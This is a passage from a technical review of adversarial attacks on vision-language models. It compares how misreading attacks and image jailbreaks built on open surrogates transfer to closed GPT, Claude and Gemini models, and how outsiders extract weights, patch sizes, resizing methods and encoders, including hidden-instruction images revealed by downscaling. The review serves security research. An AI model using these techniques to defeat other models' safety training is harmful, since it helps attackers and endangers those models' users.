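M-Attack's success rate on LLaVA varied by less than 7 points between tests, so differences in the tests probably don't explain changes of more than 30 points on GPT and Claude. The groups may have used different variants of LLaVA-1.6, which would weaken this comparison.

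The last two rows show why other comparisons need caution. AdvDiffVLM's success rate rose from 0.8% on Claude 3.5 to 32.4% on Opus 4.8, but it rose by almost as much on LLaVA, so the researchers probably ran the attack differently. The increase is therefore poor evidence that Claude became much more vulnerable, and AnyAttack's steep drop is equally poor evidence that newer models are robust.

Two tests of AttackVLM on the same closed model, GPT-4o, gave very different success rates. With the largest CLIP surrogate, Li and colleagues reported 2%, while Jia and colleagues reported 39.7% a few months later. Jia and colleagues used the stricter threshold, so the scoring rule cannot explain their higher rate. A retest of an old attack is much easier to trust when the paper also reports the attack's success rate on an unchanged open model.

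### Two retests of the same models

M-Attack's success rates against GPT-5.4 differ by 7.2 points between the two 2026 papers. With 1,000 images in each test, chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Nie and colleagues found the higher rate even though they applied a slightly stricter rule and used fewer surrogates.

Both groups tested M-Attack, FOA-Attack, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack on GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nie and colleagues reported a higher success rate for all 12 combinations of attack and model. The difference averaged 8.6 points, ranging from 0.3 for M-Attack on Sonnet 4.6 to 16.1 for M-Attack-V2 on Gemini. Both groups drew their target images at random from the same collection, so one may have drawn easier targets. Differences in the prompt or in how the services processed the images could also contribute.

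Among the newest attacks, Nie and colleagues' O-Attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, and Jia and colleagues' IAU-FOA 67.2%. The 10-point difference is close to the usual gap between the two groups' results, so it is weak evidence that O-Attack is stronger.

### The models tested in August 2026

Jia and colleagues' August 2026 tests give the cleanest comparison over time, because they used the same 1,000 image pairs as their main tests. They tried three attacks on five newer models. M-Attack-V2 averaged 41.7%, MPCAttack 45.2% and IAU-FOA 66.7%. The table compares these models with their predecessors, averaging GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 and the three versions of GPT-5.6:

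| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 41.9% | 42.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol and Terra) | 28.8% | 28.8% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

GPT-5.6 was harder to mislead than its predecessors with every attack, by 10 to 13 points. Opus 5 was slightly harder to mislead than Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to mislead than Gemini 3.5 Flash. These changes are unlikely to come from how success was measured, since the researchers kept the images and the scoring rule the same.

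Better attacks more than offset OpenAI's gains. IAU-FOA succeeded 55.7% to 61.4% of the time on the three versions of GPT-5.6, about twice as often as either older attack. It also succeeded more often on GPT-5.6 than the older attacks had on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. All these tests predate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

### Greater robustness or different features

A transfer attack can become weaker against a newer model for two reasons. The model may be more robust, meaning less sensitive to small changes in any direction, or its features may have drifted away from CLIP's, so that a perturbation computed on CLIP no longer points in a useful direction. In the linear approximation used earlier, greater robustness lowers the gradient length ‖g_v‖, while drift lowers cos θ. A provider can separate the two effects by attacking its own model with full access to the weights, but outsiders can observe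 only the combined effect.

The results on GPT-5.4 don't fit a strong form of either explanation. O-Attack misled it far more often than M-Attack did with the same three CLIP surrogates, so GPT-5.4 must still be sensitive to changes that an attacker can find using CLIP alone. It may now rely less on the features from CLIP's last layer that M-Attack exploits.

Another possibility is that newer GPT models depend less on exact colours, or process them differently. When Jia and colleagues removed the brightness and tint changes from IAU-FOA, its success rate on 100 image pairs fell much more on GPT-5.4 (from 81% to 50%) than on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (from 85% to 75%).

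"Distance from CLIP" may also be too simple a measure, because CLIP models differ from one another. Li and colleagues removed one surrogate at a time from M-Attack. Removing the CLIP model with the largest patches cut success on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3% but hardly changed it on GPT-4o. Removing the one with the smallest patches cut success from 95% to 66% on GPT-4o and from 78% to 39% on Gemini 2.0. A new version of a model could move away from one surrogate and towards another.

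Claude's results are hard to explain if closed models are generally becoming less like CLIP. M-Attack's success rate on Claude more than quadrupled between the 2025 and 2026 tests, which may mean that newer versions have more in common with the surrogates. A change in how Anthropic resizes or filters images could also have caused the increase. In either case, an attack's failure on one version of a closed model is a poor guide to whether it will fail on the next.

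### The budget and claims of invisibility

The perturbation budget affects success rates about as much as the choice of attack. O-Attack's average on six models rose by about 34 points between 8/255 and 16/255, but the individual models responded differently:

| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53% | 67% | 80.9% |
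| Grok | 57% | 72% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59% | 71% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 67% | 79.7% |

A ranking of models by robustness can depend on the perturbation budget. At 16/255, GPT-5.4 was the hardest of the six models to mislead, but at 8/255 it was misled more often than Sonnet 4.6 and about twice as often as Kimi K2.5. The rates at the two lower budgets are all whole percentages, which suggests that Nie and colleagues used about 100 images there, so differences of a few points mean little.

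Weaker attacks depend even more on a large perturbation budget. When Nie and colleagues halved the budget from 16/255 to 8/255, O-Attack's success rate fell by about two fifths, while M-Attack's fell by more than two thirds, from 39.7% to 12.2%. In 2025 tests on GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded much more often at small budgets, with rates of 82% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255, but those tests used the 0.3 threshold.

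Nie and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as "human-imperceptible", but their highest success rates come with substantial changes to the image. O-Attack changes colour values by an average of about 9 steps on the 0 to 255 scale at 16/255, and about 6 steps at 8/255. These averages don't show whether a person would notice the changes.

Two attacks with the same perturbation budget can also differ in how easy they are to see. Li and colleagues call AnyAttack's pattern easy to notice, although it had the same 16/255 budget as M-Attack. Nie and colleagues magnified O-Attack's perturbations and found clear outlines of objects from the target image.

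Some models' descriptions also mentioned that the altered images looked strange. Gemini 3.1's description of one was a "surreal, composite image" of a duck over a toy-like structure, and Qwen 3.5's described the sheep picture as digitally manipulated. People may be less sensitive to the perturbation than models are, so these descriptions don't prove that people can see it. A direct test would be to show people original and altered photographs and ask which were altered. Without such a test, it is safer to say that an image altered at 16/255 keeps its overall appearance than to call the change invisible. An attacker who needs a less noticeable change can use 8/255, where O-Attack still steers nearly half of the descriptions to the target.

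## Image jailbreaks that fail to transfer even between open models

Image jailbreaks transfer much less reliably than attacks that make a model misread an image. In the largest study of them, images that made some open-weight models comply with harmful requests had almost no effect on other open-weight models. These failures matter for closed models because withholding a model's weights protects it only if attacks computed on other models fail. Secrecy did not cause the failures in this study, since the target models' weights were public.

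### One image against more than 40 models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Most came from Prismatic, a suite that pairs different vision encoders with different language models and keeps the rest of the design similar. This let the researchers compare models that shared only an encoder or only a language model. The encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, and a combination of SigLIP and DINOv2, and the language models included Vicuna and versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

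They looked for a single image that would make a model answer many different harmful requests. They paired each request q_n with an answer a_n that complied with it, then searched for the image I that minimised

− Σ_m Σ_n log p_m(a_n | q_n, I)

where p_m is the probability that attacked model m gives to the answer. There was no perturbation budget, so every pixel could take any value. Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and how useful the models' answers to new requests were. On this scale, which runs from 0% to 100%, both refusals and nonsense score low.

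The researchers attacked 30 models one at a time. Each image worked on the attacked model but had little or no effect on any other. This held even when two models shared an encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. In the misreading experiments, by contrast, using the victim's exact encoder helped the attacker a lot.

Adding surrogates did not help either. The researchers optimised images against three different groups of eight models, and each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that transfer may fail because there are so many possible images. A 512 by 512 pixel image has 786,432 colour values with 256 possible levels each, which allows about 10^1,900,000 different images, while a typical text jailbreak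 of 20 tokens allows roughly 10^100 combinations. The search can therefore find an image that jailbreaks eight particular models without exploiting any weakness they share with other models.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they did not use the random cropping that made misreading attacks transfer better.

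Schaeffer and colleagues doubt an earlier report by Niu and colleagues that their image jailbreaks transferred between open models. Niu and colleagues counted any answer that did not begin with a stock refusal as a success, which would include nonsense, and they did not report how often the models complied without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the request from one of the published examples without an image, it produced almost the same harmful answer.

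### Close relatives of the attacked model

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to make transfer as easy as possible. They used models that started with the same encoder, language model and random connector weights, and differed in one detail of training. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5%.

| How the victim's training differed | Effect of the image on the victim |
|---|---|
| Additional training data | Score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
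| Two more passes through the same data | Score of about 40%, compared with about 30% without the attack |
| An extra first stage that trained only the connector | No transfer |

Assuming the attacked model and the victim would score the same without the attack, the jailbreak images had between a third and two thirds of their full effect on victims trained on additional data. On victims trained for two more passes through the same data, they had about a sixth. A provider that keeps training a model may therefore make old jailbreak images much less effective without intending to.

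The last row shows the most informative failure. In two-stage training, the developer trains the connector alone before training it together with the language model. The two models began with identical parts, but their connectors developed differently, and the jailbreak image did not transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as strong evidence that transfer depends on how the encoder's output enters the language model.

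Attacking several very similar models together was far more effective. Schaeffer and colleagues took nine such models, optimised an image against eight and tested it on the ninth. The ninth model's score usually came close to the maximum. The exception was again the model with two-stage training, where the attack failed even with an image that worked on all eight others. The researchers have no precise definition of "highly similar", so a provider cannot use their results to calculate how different two models must be to prevent transfer.

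### Models that turn images into tokens

Some multimodal models have no separate connector. Chameleon, an open model family from Meta, converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them in the same network as the text. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) says that leading closed models are moving towards such designs, which makes Chameleon a useful test case.

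Choosing tokens from a fixed vocabulary blocks the gradient, so the researchers replaced that step with a smooth approximation while they computed the image, much as Athalye and colleagues did with defences that hide gradients. Their best images jailbroke the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon on 72.5% of new requests but never worked on the 30-billion-parameter version. On LLaVA-1.6 they succeeded on 10.0% of requests, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request in 80.

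The 72.5% rate is misleading, however, because the researchers measured it with the approximation still in place. In a separate test with one image per request, images made with the same approximation succeeded 70.0% of the time with it in place and 0% of the time when the same model processed them normally, so their failure on other models is unsurprising. Images made with a second approximation are better evidence about transfer, because they still succeeded 47.5% of the time when the smaller Chameleon processed them normally. But they too succeeded 0% of the time on the larger Chameleon and 10.0% on LLaVA.

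The larger Chameleon was also a hard target, since it refused 98.8% of the requests without any attack. Text jailbreaks computed on the smaller model worked somewhat better, succeeding up to 6.3% of the time on the larger Chameleon and 41.3% on LLaVA. Both models were therefore vulnerable to some transferred jailbreaks, though not to these images.

### Why a jailbreak may fit only one model

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose that a change to a model's input can transfer to another model, but a change to its internal representation usually cannot. Their argument starts with two models that always give the same output.

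Let r(x) be the first model's internal vector for input x, a list of H numbers. The model multiplies it by a fixed vector w to produce its output:

s(x) = w · r(x)

The second model uses the same vectors but rotates them all by Q, so that its internal vector is Qᵀr(x) and its fixed vector is Qᵀw. The rotations cancel:

s′(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Qᵀr(x)) = w · r(x) = s(x)

The two models give the same output for every input, so any change to x that misleads the first misleads the second by the same amount.

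Now suppose the attacker adds a vector d to the internal representation instead. The first model's output changes by w · d, and the second model's by (Qᵀw) · d, which equals w · Qd. If d can have a length of at most ε, the best choice against the first model is d = εw/‖w‖, which changes its output by ε‖w‖. The fraction of this effect that carries over to the second model is

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

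where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. As with gradients, a cosine determines how well the attack transfers.

If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is almost certainly close to a right angle from w. R averages zero, and its typical size is

E|R| ≈ √(2 / (πH))

Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use vectors of 4,096 numbers, so H = 4,096 and the formula gives √(2/12,868), or about 0.012. On average, the effect on the second model is about 1.2% as large as the original effect, and it is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. The chance that even 10% of the effect carries over is less than three in a billion.

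Real models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so they also tested the idea on trained networks. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design on the same small photographs, changing only the random seed. They looked for a single perturbation that would make the classifiers mistake images of one class for another. A perturbation added to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they had not attacked. A perturbation added to an internal layer worked on the attacked classifier but had little or no effect on the others. Attacking up to seven classifiers together did not change this. Perturbations in the first layer occasionally transferred a little, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not diverged much by that point in the network.

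Attacks on language models had a similar result. The researchers optimised a series of vectors and inserted them directly before a request, bypassing the model's vocabulary. These vectors could jailbreak the attacked model but rarely worked on independently trained models that used vectors of the same length. They often worked on versions of the same Llama model that had been further trained on different data.

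The similarity scores fit the explanation. The average cosine between internal vectors was above 0.9 for the Llama versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. Yet some of the independent pairs had CKA scores as high as 0.99. Because CKA ignores rotation, two models can score highly on it and still respond differently to an inserted vector. A high CKA score between a public model and a closed one would therefore be weak evidence that jailbreak images transfer between them.

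### Where the image jailbreak gets lost

Gupta and colleagues compare an image jailbreak to a change in the model's internal representation, even though the jailbreak changes pixels, which are part of the input. They argue that the real input to a multimodal model's language model is text, and that the vectors from the image act more like a direct change to its internal activity. The analogy is most plausible for models with a separate encoder and connector, the only multimodal models they tested.

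Their experiments on Prismatic models support it. Text jailbreaks computed on pairs of these models transferred to others, with success rates between 0% and 100%, and seemed to transfer better when the models shared a language model. The researchers also optimised vectors at the point where they pass from the connector to the language model, and these transferred to other multimodal models. However, the connectors produced dissimilar vectors from ordinary images in every pair of models the researchers compared.

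Together, these results suggest that language models can share a weakness that is hard to exploit with an image, because each model's encoder and connector turn the same pixels into different vectors. An attacker cannot insert vectors into a closed service and has to send an image. To find an image that produces the harmful vectors, the attacker would need the weights of that model's encoder and connector, or of very similar ones.

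Misreading attacks also have to pass through the victim's encoder and connector, yet they transfer well, probably because training forces every model to preserve the content of an image. If a connector turned markets into kitchens, the captions would be wrong and training would correct it. Connectors may therefore use very different numbers for a market, but each one produces vectors that its own language model interprets as a market. An attacker who makes the encoder's output resemble a market can rely on the connector to pass that content to the language model. A jailbreak depends instead on how one language model reacts to unusual vectors, and nothing in ordinary training makes two connectors produce the same reaction.

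This explanation is an inference, and Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear why some adversarial images transfer between multimodal models and others do not. They note that the successful attacks often add recognisable content, aim for one particular output, or provoke generally toxic text. The failed attacks had to override a model's refusals on any request, which is harder and may push the search towards images that exploit quirks of a single model.

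Transfer may depend on the method of attack as well as its goal. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated gradients through complete models, whereas the best misreading attacks use only vision encoders. Zhang, Bai and colleagues calculated an untargeted misreading attack through the whole of BLIP-2, and it too lost much of its effect on most other models. A fair comparison of jailbreaking and misreading would use the same surrogates, budget and random cropping for both.

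### Making answers longer

*LingoLoop Attack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that falls between the two types. It alters images to make models keep writing instead of ending their answers, which wastes the provider's computing power. Like a jailbreak, it targets the language model's behaviour rather than the content of the image, but it doesn't have to overcome safety training.

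With full access to the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the attack raised the average answer from 68 tokens to 1,024, the most the researchers allowed. The effect was much weaker on other models. Images made on Qwen2.5-VL-7B lengthened the answers of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 195 tokens to 357, and images made on InternVL3-8B lengthened them from 191 to 288. Random noise alone raised the average to 231 tokens, so part of the increase is probably due to the picture looking strange.

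Fu and colleagues also sent 50 images made on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to two closed models. They report that GPT-4o wrote 22.7% more words and Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.6% more, but it is unclear whether they are comparing against unaltered images or an older attack. If the baseline is unaltered images, these increases are not much larger than the 19% that random noise caused on the open model. This is weak evidence that an attack on a language model's behaviour can transfer to a closed model, and the effect is far smaller than on the open model used to make the images.

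### Claims of transfer in 2026

More recent attacks have had more success. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, restricted the search in ways that respond to the problem of too much freedom. Their attack, UltraBreak, favours smooth images that still work after random shifts and rotations. It also rewards answers with the intended meaning instead of one exact wording. The attack comes with specially worded prompts, so the researchers tested the prompts by themselves as well. These are the success rates on a standard set of harmful requests, with Qwen2-VL-7B as the only surrogate:

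| | Surrogate | Average of four other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording alone | 10% | 26% |
| Wording and an unrestricted image | 63% | 30% |
| Wording and the UltraBreak image | 73% | 58% |

The unrestricted image worked well on the surrogate but added only about 4 points on the other models, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would have predicted. The restricted image added about 32 points. One of the four models, LLaVA-1.6, complied with 91% of the requests with the wording alone, so the image could add little there. Without LLaVA-1.6, average compliance rises from 4% with the wording alone to 46% with the UltraBreak image. The largest gain was on Qwen-VL-Chat, from the same developer as the surrogate.

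The restricted images contained shapes that resembled text. Cui and colleagues argue that many models learn to read text in pictures, so these shapes act as a cue that different models recognise. If so, UltraBreak and misreading attacks transfer for much the same reason, since both use features that most models learn in training.

The gains on closed models were smaller. On a milder set of requests, UltraBreak raised the success rate from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 50 requests, so the attack added only five to seven successes per model. Cui and colleagues did not report how well the prompt wording worked by itself on these models, and the wording may account for some of the gain. All three models were small by their providers' standards.

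*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for transfer. Images made on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 70.0% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6% on Gemma 3 12B. With plain text, both models gave harmful answers to only about 5% of the requests. The attack also succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These attacks did not need the victim's weights, but they are not pure transfer attacks because the attacker had to query the victim beforehand. For each victim, Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained two small classifiers on its earlier responses to jailbreak images. One predicts whether the victim will answer, and the other whether the answer will be harmful. They used these predictions to guide the search.

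But that feedback may not explain most of the success. The researchers also tested FORCE, an earlier attack designed to make images depend less on the surrogate's particular features, which appears to need no responses from the victim. It succeeded 66.1% of the time on InternVL3.5 and 74.6% on Gemma 3, both about 4 points lower than the attack that uses feedback. If these results hold up, image jailbreaks can now transfer well between unrelated open models.

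For requests about malware, the attack succeeded on InternVL3.5 9.6% of the time with images made using that model's own weights, but 28.1% of the time with images made on Qwen3-VL. Full access should help an attacker, so the rates for single categories may be unreliable. The researchers also seem to have searched for images that worked on one request at a time, which is easier than finding the universal images that Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. Even so, the failures in 2024 were partly due to the methods available then, and it is no longer safe to assume that image jailbreaks fail on other models.

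### What withholding the weights protects

Keeping a model's weights secret protects it more against image jailbreaks than against misreading attacks. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, an attacker with the weights could raise a model's harmfulness score from about 15% to 87.5%, while an attacker with only unrelated models could barely change it. Withholding the weights would have prevented nearly all of that increase. The best misreading attack in Jia and colleagues' comparison succeeded on closed models 75% of the time, so having the weights could have raised its success rate by at most 25 percentage points.

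The newer attacks have probably reduced this advantage. With full access, Zhang, Hu and colleagues jailbroke three open models 84% to 98% of the time, roughly twice their rates on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is rough because the closed models are larger and may have stronger safety training or separate filters. It still suggests that an attacker with a closed model's weights would succeed much more often.

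A provider can lose this protection without publishing the model itself. Schaeffer and colleagues found that images made using eight close relatives of a model worked on it almost as well as images made using its own weights. Releasing an earlier checkpoint, or several versions with slightly different training, could therefore expose the version that stays closed. Releasing a model of a different size seems less risky, since images made on the smaller Chameleon did not work on the larger one. However, that is a single pair of models, and the larger one refused almost everything.

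The danger is greatest for companies that build a private product on a public model, because attackers can use the public model even if the company keeps its own, similar weights secret. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) describes jailbreak images made on a public base model that also worked on privately fine-tuned versions of it. The attack imitates the effects of fine-tuning by slightly disturbing the base model's vision encoder while the image is being optimized, so that the image does not depend on the exact public weights. It also uses specially worded prompts, which may account for some of its success.

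Some jailbreaks, such as FigStep, don't require access to a model's weights. FigStep puts a harmful request into an image as written text, and a model that can read the text may follow it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that it succeeded 17.3% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 19.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Withholding the weights doesn't stop this kind of attack, because the attacker never calculates a gradient.

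## How much of a hidden model can be inferred or replaced from outside

The public can still query a closed model, and an attacker can use its answers to train a surrogate that more closely matches it or to infer facts that the provider has not published. Some of these facts are easy to recover, but not all of them make transfer attacks much more effective.

### Training a substitute on the model's answers

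Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, targeted handwritten-digit classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The researchers had supplied the training images but could not see the resulting weights. They sent images to each service, trained a local surrogate model on the returned labels, and used the surrogate's gradients to choose further images to send.

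MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed on its substitute. After 800 queries to each service, the rates were 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google. MetaMind's substitute labelled only 81% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the original, so a substitute can be useful to an attacker without being a good copy. The substitutes' gradients correlated with the targets' gradients, as the linear approximation used earlier would require.

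These rates are weak evidence about current multimodal models. The digits were tiny grey images with ten possible labels, any wrong label counted as a success, and each pixel could change by 30% of its full range, almost five times what a limit of 16/255 allows. Targeted attacks on a richer commercial classifier succeeded much less often at the time. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that only 18% of the targeted examples that Liu and colleagues computed on several public models transferred to the image-labelling service Clarifai.

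Copying a large model from scratch is very expensive. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues that only a handful of companies could build a substitute for GPT-3, and that they would be easy to trace. But an attacker can now adjust an open multimodal model to imitate a closed one, a process called distillation. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) did this with 500 image queries, which cost about $34 for GPT-5.2 and $27 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

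The low price does not mean that the result is a close copy. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the general method as choosing the surrogate S that minimises

Σ loss(S(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the victim's answer to query xᵢ. This rewards a surrogate for giving the same answers to the attacker's queries. A transfer attack needs the surrogate's answers to change in the same way as the victim's when the pixels change slightly. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a similar distinction from earlier research, between matching a model on natural inputs and matching it on adversarial ones too. Five hundred answers of at most 200 tokens amount to no more than 100,000 tokens, far too little to determine the hundreds of millions of weights in a large vision encoder.

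An attacker may be able to use a model that someone else has distilled. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, note that Anthropic has publicly accused other developers of distilling Claude through its commercial service. If one of them released the resulting weights, anyone could download an imitation of Claude. But Huang and colleagues expect a distilled model to inherit its teacher's behavior mainly on the kind of task used for distillation. A model trained on Claude's answers about code might still process images quite differently. To test whether distillation improves transfer, researchers could compute the same misreading attack on an open model before and after distillation, then compare how well the two resulting attacks transfer to the teacher. No published study appears to have done this with current closed models.

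### Recovering weights from a commercial model

Training a substitute imitates a model's behaviour without recovering its weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered some of the weights themselves. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal vector g(p), which depends on the prompt p, by a matrix W:

z = W g(p)

The result z contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. It is much longer than g(p). LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens but internal vectors of only 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. If g(p) has h numbers, every possible z must therefore lie in a space of only h dimensions. Place the scores for many prompts side by side in a table Q, and

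rank(Q) ≤ h

The rank is the number of independent columns. It rises as the attacker adds prompts and normally stops at h, so the attacker learns the model's width. The attacker can also recover W from the same table, apart from an unknown h by h matrix that mixes its columns.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, along with their widths of 1,024 and 2,048, for $4 and $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed those widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the final layers of these two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not do so.

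This falls far short of recovering a vision encoder. In a multimodal model with encoder f and connector M, the scores for an image x are z = W g(M(f(x))), leaving out the text prompt. The gradient an attacker needs is

∂ℓ/∂x = J_fᵀ J_Mᵀ J_gᵀ Wᵀ ∂ℓ/∂z

where ℓ is the loss and each J holds the derivatives of one part of the model. Knowing W supplies one factor in this product. The factors for the encoder, the connector and the rest of the language model stay hidden, and these determine which pixels matter. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond one layer.

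Their attack also relied on optional features of the services that returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the score of chosen tokens. After the researchers reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. A provider could also mislead the attacker about the model's width. In a test, the researchers made the open model GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

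### Inferring how a service resizes images

Outsiders have had more success inferring preprocessing. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the cells in pictures of coloured grids. When the cell size was a multiple of the patch size, no patch contained an edge between cells, and the models often miscounted. The cell sizes at which accuracy fell sharply therefore revealed the patch size.

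The researchers inferred that Claude 3.7 and 4.5 used 14-pixel patches and that GPT-4.1-mini used 16-pixel patches. They also concluded that GPT-4o resized images to 512 by 512 pixels and used 16-pixel patches. They estimate that a basic version of the test costs $10 to $50 per model. The patch sizes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's later documentation are exactly double the inferred ones, as they would be if the services merged four small patches into one token.

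*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company Trail of Bits inferred a different part of preprocessing, the method a service uses to shrink images. The company sent test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and could typically identify both the algorithm and its software implementation from the distortions. It then attacked several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, with images containing hidden written instructions that appeared only after shrinking. The attack needed no surrogate, but it shows that outsiders can discover an unpublished resizing method.

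Hu and colleagues also measured how much knowing a model's preprocessing helps a transfer attack. At a budget of 8/255, their ordinary attack made GPT-4o report the target 78.5% of the time and Claude 3.7 13.5% of the time. Adapting the attack to each model's preprocessing raised the rates to 86.5% and 18.5%. That suggests hiding the preprocessing lowers the attack's success rate by about 8 points for GPT-4o and 5 for Claude 3.7. These are rough estimates, because the adapted attack was also designed to fail on the other model, which may have reduced its success on the intended one. Most of the adapted attacks still failed on Claude 3.7, so hidden preprocessing was probably not the main reason for its resistance.

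### Identifying the vision encoder

Knowing which encoder the model uses would probably help an attacker more. In the earlier rough estimate for LLaVA, the gain was about 19 percentage points. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, developed a way to identify the encoder by elimination. For each candidate, they made images that looked nothing like a reference photograph but that the candidate mapped to almost the same vector. If a service treated these images like the photograph, it probably used that encoder.

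The method identified the right encoder in 16 of 18 image classifiers and returned no match for the other two. When the researchers removed the right encoder from the candidates, the method picked a wrong one in one of six tests. It also identified the CLIP model in LLaVA-1.5-13B from seven candidates, though by a fairly small margin (a similarity score of 0.73, against 0.66 for the runner-up). The researchers estimate that testing costs at most about $100 per candidate. Nearly all of that is for querying the candidate encoders, so the service under investigation would receive only about 50 test images per candidate.

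No published study appears to have identified the vision encoder of a commercial GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Fu, Sun and colleagues could identify an encoder only if it was on their list, and a provider's private encoder would not be. LLaVA also uses its CLIP encoder unchanged, whereas further training could change how an encoder responds to such artificial images. Some models have no encoder to identify, including Fuyu, which *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) examines. Patch size is not enough to identify an encoder either, since Hu and colleagues found 14-pixel patches in both Qwen2.5-VL and Claude.

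Training data is also difficult to recover. *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) compares methods of telling whether a model was trained on a particular image. On three older open models, the existing methods it reports were right between 47% and 67% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. Demontis and colleagues' results suggest that attackers may have little use for this information anyway.

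### What queries add to a transfer attack

An attacker can also use queries to improve each adversarial image directly. This is easiest with services that return a label, because the attacker can see when the label changes. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an untargeted attack of this kind that can work within 50 queries per image, and tests it on CLIP and four commercial labelling services. A multimodal model's free-text answers are harder to use as feedback, particularly when the attacker wants a specific wrong description.

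Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, compared the two approaches on current closed models. Their attack, VISTA, covers parts of a photograph and asks a model about what remains. The changes in its answers indicate which regions matter most, and the attack concentrates the perturbation there. It calculates all gradients on open surrogates. One version questions the victim, and the other questions the open model Qwen3-VL and sends the victim nothing until the image is ready. These are the success rates at 16/255:

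| Victim | Questions put to Qwen3-VL | Questions put to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% |

Querying the victim model raised the attack's success rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points. It took 121 queries per image and cost $0.15 to $0.21 per image. The researchers tested only 100 image pairs, so these gains could be due to chance, although all three were positive.

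The rates are high partly because the researchers used the lenient similarity threshold of 0.3. Their results for older attacks on Claude also look doubtful, because they report 9% for M-Attack on Sonnet 4.6, while two other groups found about 43% under stricter rules. These problems matter less for the comparison between the two versions of VISTA, which used the same surrogates, images and scoring.

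Adding queries does not necessarily make a weak attack effective. The query-based version of AttackVLM, the 2023 method, succeeded no more than 3% of the time on these three models.

### What a provider can detect or limit

A defender of closed models can reply that controlling access matters more than hiding facts about the model. A provider that hosts its own model can record every query, limit how many each customer sends, close accounts, and withdraw features, as OpenAI and Google did after Carlini and colleagues' report. A developer that has released the weights can't do any of this to someone running the model on their own machine.

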